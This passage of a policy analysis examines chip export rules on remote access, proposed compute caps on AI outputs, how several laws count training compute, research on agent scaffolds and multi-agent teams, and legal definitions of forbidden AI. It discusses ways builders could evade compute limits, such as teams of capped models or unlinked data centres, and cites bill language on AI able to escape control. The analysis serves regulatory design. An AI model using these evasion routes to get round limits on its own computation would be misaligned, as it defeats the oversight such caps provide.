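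A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can still use one over the internet if a data centre operator in another country owns it. Officials had long known about remote use. An older BIS guide, *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, told applicants to state whether anyone would use a computer remotely, and from where. But this disclosure helped only if the export needed a licence and the owner already knew who the users would be.

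By 2026, Chinese AI companies were legally renting Nvidia chips overseas often enough to worry the US government. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that a US agency was mapping how they did so. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

According to BIS (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule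 by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, the score used in the chip rules, added up across chips. That is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that the total can cover one data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them as a single system. The 1990s controls lacked such an aggregation rule. It is feasible now because data centre operators know how many chips they have and how much each customer rents.

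Other terms of the rule prevent simpler forms of avoidance. The rule applies if an owner later changes how the chips are used, even if that owner had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but American-owned customers are exempt.

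The definition of linked data centres is likely to be the weak point. Training one large model across several sites requires fast connections between them, which would probably make them count as linked. Running a finished model for many users doesn't require such connections, since each site can answer different requests. A company might therefore be able to run a model on chips in several unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up to BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The law firm also calls some of the government's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable".

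Regulating access takes more work than regulating objects. A customs officer can inspect a chip once, at the border, but a data centre operator has to find out who owns each customer, track how much computing power the customer uses, and check again when its needs or ownership change. The rule also depends on what the seller knows, so it raises the same problems of proof as catch-all clauses.

### Whether chip controls have worked

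The new rule had its first reported effect within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

Supporters of chip controls can cite the planned $150 million rental abroad as evidence that Chinese companies lack a good substitute, since a company would have little reason to plan one if it could get equally good chips at home. Supply within China has also been limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Separate controls on chipmaking machines make it hard for Chinese manufacturers to expand.

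The best evidence against the controls comes from Chinese developers' results with the chips they could get. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2022 limits. Critics also argue that the controls cost American companies sales and give Chinese customers a reason to support domestic chipmakers, which could leave the United States with less influence later.

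DeepSeek's success is strong evidence against the 2022 thresholds but weaker evidence against chip controls in general. An H800 did the arithmetic used in AI about as fast as an H100, so the 2022 rule barely limited the most important ability. A cluster of 2,048 H800s would have nearly three times the computing power that the 2026 rule allows for remote access. Moonshot's cancelled deal is also limited evidence, because the company may still find other chips.

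Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones in late 2026. Supporters of the controls can attribute that gap to them, and critics can reply that it is small after four years. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, since American companies also had more money to spend on computing. The February deadline should provide a better test because, unless the government grants many licences, it will cut off a large source of computing power at a known date. If releases are then delayed at the companies that relied on rented chips, but not at those with their own supply, the rule will probably be the reason.

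## How a proposed compute cap counts systems built from several models

A compute cap would limit how much computation goes into an AI system, whoever owns the hardware, whereas chip rules limit the hardware a company can buy or rent. Aguirre's proposed cap would add up the computation behind every model that helped to produce an answer, which is more than current EU, California or New York law counts.

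### The two caps

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate at which a running system computes at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By Aguirre's rough conversion, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that rate. When he published the essay in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 1% of either limit.

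The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI) from disrupting society. By AGI he means AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. To manage AGI, he relies more on other rules, including strict liability for developers and tiered regulation. A system strong in two of the three AGI properties would need independent audits and evidence that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. For a system strong in all three, a regulator would also have to approve a safety plan before training began. Any model over either cap would be illegal until countries agreed to raise that cap.

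*Keep the Future Human* recommends composite systems whose parts are all far from AGI, and it requires that they be under strict human control. In *Engineering the future*, it says that people must make the important decisions and that anything the system does on its own must come with a guarantee, meaning a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025, engineers could prove such things only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

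Aguirre thinks a cap on computation would encourage systems built from several models. They take more engineering than a single huge model, and the cap would make the extra work worthwhile. But a regulator could not use FLOP counts to tell such a system from a forbidden agent built the same way, because the cap does not measure how well people control the system.

The essay also describes the total cap in more than one way. The main proposal applies it to all the compute that goes into an output, but the appendices apply it to a training run or a model. The difference matters mainly for systems built from several models. A limit on outputs would add up their compute, while a limit on each model would allow any number of models of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to work together, subject only to the cap on rate.

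### The compute causal graph

To apply that limit, someone has to decide which computations are behind an output. Aguirre's Appendix A does this with a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. For a report written by an AI model, the count would go as follows:

1. Count the computation the model did while writing the report.
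2. Add the computation used to train the model and prepare its training data.
3. If another AI model produced any of the input or training data, add that model's computation and training as well, and keep going back in the same way.
4. Stop wherever a human made a significant change to the input.

The count includes any earlier computation that could physically have affected the output, unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

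The total computation used for an output is called its Output Compute, and the total for a model is called its Training Compute. The main proposal limits Output Compute to 10²⁷ FLOP. To find the rate of computation, a regulator would divide the extra computation used for the next output by the time between one output and the next. For a model running steadily, the rate is roughly the speed of the computers it runs on.

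The appendix applies these definitions to models made from other models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on narrower data. A fine-tuned model's total includes both the original and the new training. Distillation is training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, and the smaller model's total includes the training of both. A developer therefore cannot get under the cap by distilling a model that was over it. If a developer trains several models and a person decides which to discard, the discarded ones do not count.

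### Three calculations

The essay has no worked examples with several models. The calculations below apply its definitions to hypothetical systems.

In the first case, a company links six separately trained models, each trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each model is at a fifth of the cap, but the total compute used to produce an output that draws on all six is at least 6 × 2 × 10²⁶ = 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the output is illegal.

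In the second example, a company trains one base model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it into twenty specialists, using 10²⁴ FLOP for each. If all twenty work on an output, the total before they start is 5 × 10²⁶ + 20 × 10²⁴ = 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the cap. The base model's training counts only once because the graph is a set of computations, and all the specialists share that one computation.

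Aguirre does not discuss shared bases, so a statute would have to settle how to count them. Adding the twenty Training Compute figures would give about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the cap. Counting the base once fits the definition better and is fairer, since the twenty specialists share the same general training. But it also makes specialising a single base the way to build a large team with the least counted compute. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP left under the cap would be enough to train up to 500 specialists, if running them used no compute.

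The third calculation concerns the cap on rate. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does about two operations per active parameter, meaning each weight it uses for that token. Suppose a model has 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters and each copy handles 50 tokens per second:

- Operations per token: 2 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10¹¹
- Operations per second for one copy: 4 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 2 × 10¹³
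- Copies at the cap: 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 5 × 10⁶

In principle, then, one system could run five million copies at once. The real number would be lower, because long texts need extra operations and a regulator might measure the rate by the chips' top speed, which they rarely reach. But even 500,000 copies would be a very large group of agents.

The total cap could restrict such a group more than the cap on rate does, because computation done while running also counts towards the total. Suppose the twenty specialists run at the full permitted rate and share a memory, so that each output depends on all their earlier work. They would use up their remaining 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 56 days. They could then lawfully continue only if they lost the memory or a person significantly changed it. The rule would thus favour systems in which people stay involved, which is what Aguirre wants.

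### Weak points in the count

That result depends on what counts as a significant human change, which the appendix does not define. An engineer who rewrites a plan before passing it to the next model has probably made one, while a clerk who approves thousands of messages a day and corrects an occasional word probably hasn't. Many cases fall in between, and how they are classified could change the count. If a person edits every message that passes between the six models in the first example, and the edits count as significant, each model's output might have only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP behind it. A regulator could list factors to consider, as ATF did for "readily", but would probably face the same complaints about vagueness. Since doubtful computations count, it would at least be natural to make the operator prove that the change was significant.

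AI-written text is a harder problem. Developers train models on text from the internet, much of which now comes from other models. Under a literal reading, the graph includes the training of every model whose writing ended up in the data. If the data contained text from ten separately trained models of 10²⁶ FLOP each, a new model would reach the cap before its own training began. Nobody could calculate the total, because web pages rarely record which model wrote them.

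The count also requires records that no single company has. A builder might combine models from two companies with a third model that anyone can download, without knowing how much computation went into any of them. Keep the Future Human proposes quarterly estimates at first, and later a cryptographic certificate of total FLOP attached to each output.

Each model's certificate would have to identify the training runs behind it as well as their total compute, and someone would have to keep a register of those runs. Suppose two models each have a certified total of 5.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If both are specialists made from the same base model, their combined total is 5.02 × 10²⁶, because the base is counted once. If they share no training, their combined total is 1.002 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap.

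Aguirre would also enforce the caps through the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working until a remote "governor" renewed its permission. These controls suit training, but models that only send each other text do not need fast connections between chips. Enforcing a limit on the size of chip clusters would therefore not reveal that models in different data centres were working together.

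Better algorithms would weaken any fixed cap, whether on single models or composite systems. *Keep the Future Human* cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI improved at the same rate, a developer could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with about 10²⁵ FLOP after five years. Aguirre admits that, at that rate, a cap would not stay useful for long.

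His plan would let an international agency lower the cap. Because the cap applies to outputs, lowering it would also make it illegal to run some models that were lawful when developers trained them. The agency could exempt those models, as ATF exempted conversion devices made before November 1981, but builders could then keep using the exempted models as components.

### What existing laws count

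Under the AI laws of the EU, California and New York, compute thresholds determine who must assess risks or publish reports. If a model's compute is undercounted, its developer may therefore avoid some of these duties, whereas under Aguirre's plan the model would escape a ban.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that when a developer merges the weights of several models into one, the computation used to train all of them counts toward this total. So does the computation used to generate AI-written training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples of such data and trains on the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts.

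The guidelines do not count the computation used to generate publicly accessible AI-written text, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This avoids the impossible search that the causal graph would require, although a developer might be able to exclude the computation behind its own synthetic data by publishing the data. The guidelines also exclude the training of the larger model in distillation, which Aguirre's rule counts. They total computation separately for each model, so six models that exchange messages have six totals, whereas merging them into one model would produce a single total.

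Under a separate test in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a base of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁶, far more than the 10²⁴ used for each specialist in the second calculation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

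According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the high limit is meant to spare most companies that adapt existing models. But because the test applies to each modification separately, three companies could apparently each add 30 percent of the original model's computation in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them reaching the one-third limit. The guidelines are not binding, and they leave room for judgement in individual cases. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

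California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other "material modifications" by the developer. However, SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount. Under a literal reading, a company that used only 10²⁴ operations to modify another firm's model might fall outside that definition.

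New York briefly had a broader definition. The original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), it also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate bill defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The clause applied to a model because of its origin, like a drug law that covers derivatives of a listed chemical.

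In March 2026, before its law took effect, New York removed the distillation clause and the cost test as part of changes that brought the law closer to California's. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model almost as SB 53 does and uses California's definition of a frontier developer. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if it passes 10²⁶ operations itself. Even so, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

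| Rule | Threshold | Fine-tuning | Larger model used in distillation | Separate models working together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's cap on outputs | 10²⁷ | Added | Added | Added, with a shared base counted once |
| EU guidelines | 10²⁵ | Added for the original provider; one-third test for others | Not added | Not added |
| California and amended New York law | 10²⁶ | Added | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

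A federal bill would follow the same approach as the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later modifications toward it. The bill also sorts developers into tiers, and *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the upper two depend partly on a company's total spending on AI development over 36 months. A company could not reduce that total by dividing its work among many models, but the bill would apply only if the company had first trained one model above the threshold.

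Some American texts mention combinations of software. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill says that modifying a covered model included giving it tools or combining it with other software, which describes a scaffold well. SB 53 excludes harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. But each of these provisions applies only if at least one model is above the threshold. Twelve separately trained models of 9 × 10²⁵ operations each total 1.08 × 10²⁷, which is over Aguirre's cap, but neither California's law nor New York's would treat any of them as a frontier model.

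Even the simpler counts are hard for outsiders to check. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, three civil society groups and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

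California must review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under the text published by AGORA, officials must consider how simple a definition is, whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of one developer's training compute does fairly well on the first two criteria, but a causal graph would do badly on all three because its total depends on other companies' records and on which models a builder later combines.

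## What limited models can do when they are combined

Adding up the computation of separate models is worthwhile only if a builder can combine capped models into a system that can do things none of them can do alone. A builder might give one model tools and a memory, run many copies of it, or put different specialised models under a planner. Researchers have tested scaffolds around single models far more than teams of specialised models.

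### Tools and memory around one model

Developers test agents on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks such as fixing real bugs in open-source software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent on programming tasks in a scaffold designed for software work and 34 percent in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46 percent in the first scaffold and 12 percent in the second. When six leading models all used the same standard scaffold on a related benchmark, their scores differed by only 4.9 points.

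Scaffolds also matter outside programming. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested whether the choice of scaffold could change a model's score by at least 10 points on a benchmark for general assistants. The difference reached 28 points across three scaffolds and five models, according to *Mingbird* (2026), a paper about a scaffold for small models that run on a personal computer.

Leading models resemble each other, so these comparisons do not show how far a scaffold can lift a much weaker model. Scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, are more useful for that. They come from one software benchmark:

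| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% |

GPT-4o scored higher with its best scaffold than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with its worst. But even with its best scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost 20 points lower than the Opus models did with their worst. On these figures, a good scaffold can make up for a small difference between models but not a large one.

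The gap between scaffolds is also narrower for the Opus models, which suggests that strong models depend less on their scaffold. The gap is narrower partly because a model that already solves 73 percent of the tasks has less room to improve. The best scaffold removed about 20 percent of GPT-4o's failures, 30 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 16 percent of the Opus models'. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code scored 76.8 percent, almost as much as the most elaborate one.

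Some of the variation comes from training. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus did 20.5 percent better in its own developer's scaffold than in the benchmark's general one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports steady performance across several scaffolds and links this to the variety of tools and formats in the model's training data.

Small tests can exaggerate all these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but repeating one run with identical settings moved it by 2. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a new scaffold can also change which tasks a system solves without raising its total.

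In *Beyond Compute*, Watson warns that compute thresholds may give false reassurance because "post-training enhancements" improve a finished model without expensive retraining, and cites a 2023 analysis of these enhancements. An early forecast put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a software benchmark at 33 percent with little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2 percent with a lot.

### Many copies of one model

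Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the problem as equals, some did both, and in others the members worked separately and a program joined their answers. The table compares the single agents with whichever kind of team did best:

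| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines what they find. The planning tasks can't be split this way because each move depends on the one before. A single agent could craft an item in three steps, while a team used much of its budget on messages about those steps. The worst teams scored 70 percent below the single agent on planning.

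Using a team instead of a single agent changed the score by −0.3 percent on average across all tasks and kinds of team. Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Teams whose members worked separately averaged 37 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for single agents, so extra copies did not help without some way to check and combine their work.

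The equal budgets make this a fair test of organisation, but the results understate what a builder could gain by evading a cap on training, because such a builder could spend far more on running the team than on running one agent. The results for software repair and command-line work are also less certain than the others, since each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Larger teams of agents need more coordination. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This finding is about efficiency, so a builder willing to accept the extra processing might still get a better result from a larger team.

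### A million steps without an error

Copies of a model can also check each other's work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks, because one mistake ruins the rest of the solution.

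The system had each agent choose a single move in the puzzle. Several agents answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from faulty reasoning. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

If each answer is right with probability *p*, the required lead is *k* votes and the task has *s* steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake is roughly

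(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

Suppose a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, its chance of making over a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. If the model instead answers repeatedly at each move until one answer leads by three votes, the chance is about 99.9 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

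Voting makes a mostly reliable model very reliable, but it does not help when the model seldom finds the right answer. By the same formula, if a model gets a step right only 40 percent of the time and usually makes the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its chance of getting that step right to about 23 percent.

Meyerson and colleagues also put the strategy for the puzzle in every prompt, so the agents only had to carry it out. The main experiment therefore shows that a team of weak models can carry out a very long plan, which matters for autonomy, but not that the team could devise one. The researchers describe early success with a version that divides tasks by itself, which they tried on multiplying large numbers.

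### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published example is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down, 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem on the Euler equations in about 50 hours.

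All of them ran on a frontier model that OpenAI describes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its strongest announced model at the time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the public had no access to the frontier model. The result therefore does not show what weak models can do in large numbers.

It is better evidence of what using many agents adds to a strong model. At 50 tokens per second, one agent would need about 82 years to write 130 billion tokens. The agents also pursued many approaches at once, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove the conjecture. But OpenAI's staff gave the agents the Euler result, moved them to a better version of the model partway through, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller team of agents, so nobody can tell whether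 1,000 agents would have found the proof a few weeks later or never.

A well-funded builder could afford to copy the method. The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

### Teams of different models

A team of specialist models most closely resembles the evasion that a cap has to prevent, but there is the least evidence about it. Each of the 260 configurations that Kim and colleagues tested paired one model with one way of organising agents. Meyerson and colleagues used the same model in every role and left mixed teams to later work. Watson mentions a 2024 result in which the combined answers of several models beat those of the individual models, but combining answers is much simpler than having a planner direct specialists.

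Mixed teams may do better than copies because a specialist, unlike a copy, can contribute knowledge that the other models lack. Different models may also make different mistakes, which makes voting more effective. In the Hanoi experiment, one move took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept getting it wrong. But a planner that is too weak to divide a problem sensibly could waste good specialists, and specialists made from one base model may share its blind spots.

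### Where the ability lies

Some researchers think that the ability lies in the base model and that a scaffold or team only brings it out. The survey supports this view, since a better model raised scores far more than a better scaffold did. The results of Kim and colleagues also support it. More capable models did better however the agents were organised, and teams added little where a single agent was already good. On this view, a cap on each model also limits anything someone builds from it.

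Others think that organisation itself adds ability. No single run of GPT-4.1 mini could have made a million correct moves. Meyerson and colleagues write that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for superintelligent systems, if engineers organise them well. They consider this safer than building ever larger models, because each small agent sees only its own step. A builder evading a cap could use the same method with fewer precautions.

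The two sides partly mean different things by ability. GPT-4.1 mini could already choose almost any single move correctly, and organising those choices produced a solution. The two sides disagree mainly about how many difficult tasks consist of steps that a weak model can do, and whether weak models can find those steps without help. Financial analysis and the Hanoi puzzle suggest that some tasks can be divided this way. Inventing a new proof or a new kind of weapon may require a step that no amount of division makes easy, in which case a team of weak models would get stuck.

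A suitable experiment would set a cap well below the frontier, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, to keep the cost down. Using the same training methods throughout, researchers would build and compare:

- the best single model under the cap, in a good scaffold
- a team of copies of that model
- a team of different specialists, each under the cap
- a single model trained with ten times the cap, in the same scaffold

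The tasks would have to be new, and nobody could give the agents a plan. Each system would get the same amount of computation, and the researchers would repeat the test with increasing amounts. They would also let the single capped model try each task as many times as the team had agents, and record whether any attempt succeeded.

The base-model view would be right if the teams solved only tasks that the capped model sometimes solved alone, because they would just be finding its good answers more reliably. If they solved tasks on which every separate attempt failed, organisation would be adding something. Regulators should worry most if a team catches up with the larger model as the team grows, because a limit on each model would then only delay a determined builder.

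### Current models and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The first four figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a 10²⁷ cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 15% |
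| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 10²⁷ | About 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 80 to 160% |

The figure for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* reached a similar number by estimating what a 300-megawatt cluster could do in three months.

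The range for GPT-6 Astra is a rough estimate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained it on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). If we assume the training run lasted three months, 100,000 chips running at 40 percent of a top speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would do about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Less precise arithmetic, which many developers now use, would double that.

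The strongest models of 2026 are probably close to or above the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, and most earlier ones are well below it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the team experiments, used less than a tenth of the cap. A builder who obeyed the cap would have much better components than GPT-4.1 mini, so results from weak models may understate what that builder could assemble.

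Many components will also be available. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Aguirre's cap would rule out a system that combined ten of these models, but it would allow a very large team of copies of one.

The Navier–Stokes run shows how large a task can fit under the caps on computation. If OpenAI's model used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.03 percent of the cap on total computation. Spread over 88 hours, that is less than 1 percent of Aguirre's cap on rate. Even if reading took fifty times as much computation as writing, the run would have fitted under both caps. It could have been illegal only because of the computation used to train the model.

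## Defining a forbidden AI agent by what it can do

A capability-based definition classifies a system by the tasks it can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. It would treat an agent assembled from capped models the same as an agent that runs on a single huge model. Several drafters have tried to write such a definition, though most also included a compute threshold.

### Existing wordings

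Aguirre defines "strong autonomy" in an appendix that sorts AI systems into risk tiers. The EU's AI Act refers to "high-impact capabilities". In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence in a bill on testing, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also defined it, in a September 2026 bill to ban it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises their definition, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports the accompanying threshold.

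| Text | Capability | Covers a system that someone could easily change? | Compute threshold beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, "strong autonomy" | Many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | Yes | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, for the banned tier |
| EU AI Act | Abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models | No | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption |
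| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Long autonomous operation, human-level performance in most domains, and potential to change itself and escape control | Yes | 10²⁶ operations |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | Yes, for human-level performance | 10²⁵ operations, for a separate pause |

Aguirre's phrase for the third column is "can easily be made to perform", and both American bills use "can easily be modified to exhibit". These phrases serve the same purpose as "readily be converted" in the Gun Control Act, since a developer could not avoid them by leaving out a tool or a memory. Neither Aguirre's text nor the bills specify how easy the change must be.

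The EU's wording stays up to date because its standard rises with the most advanced models. For the same reason, it does not correspond to any fixed level of danger. If a cap kept every model weak, the term would still cover the most advanced of them. It would also miss a strong team of models slightly weaker than the most advanced ones, because the Act applies the term to each model individually.

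The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence broadly, but the definition only guides what government testers look for. Developers would have to submit a system for testing only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A team of smaller models could therefore have all three traits in the definition without anyone having to submit it. The energy secretary could propose a different trigger, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

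The Sanders–Casar ban applies directly to capabilities, so its exact wording matters more. The sponsors' summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Stan describes the bill's text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, a harder standard to meet. Some systems may already meet the summary's definition. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose models had reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks. Yet Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

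Violating the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison, so a judge might apply the rule of lenity and read a word like "easily" narrowly. The question may never reach a judge, because the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create* (2026).

The national policy briefs that accompany *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit both superintelligence and specific abilities that would come before it, such as automated AI research and hacking. ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, defines superintelligence as AI smarter than humans "across a general range of tasks" in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would require a company to demonstrate that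 an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before running it. This puts the burden of proof on the builder, who knows most about the system.

The US government changed its term for AI in 2026, but this did not affect any of these definitions. President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. An executive order of 29 September then directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for all AI, but it did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The new term applies even to a spam filter, which no ban on superintelligence would cover.

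### Bans that come too late

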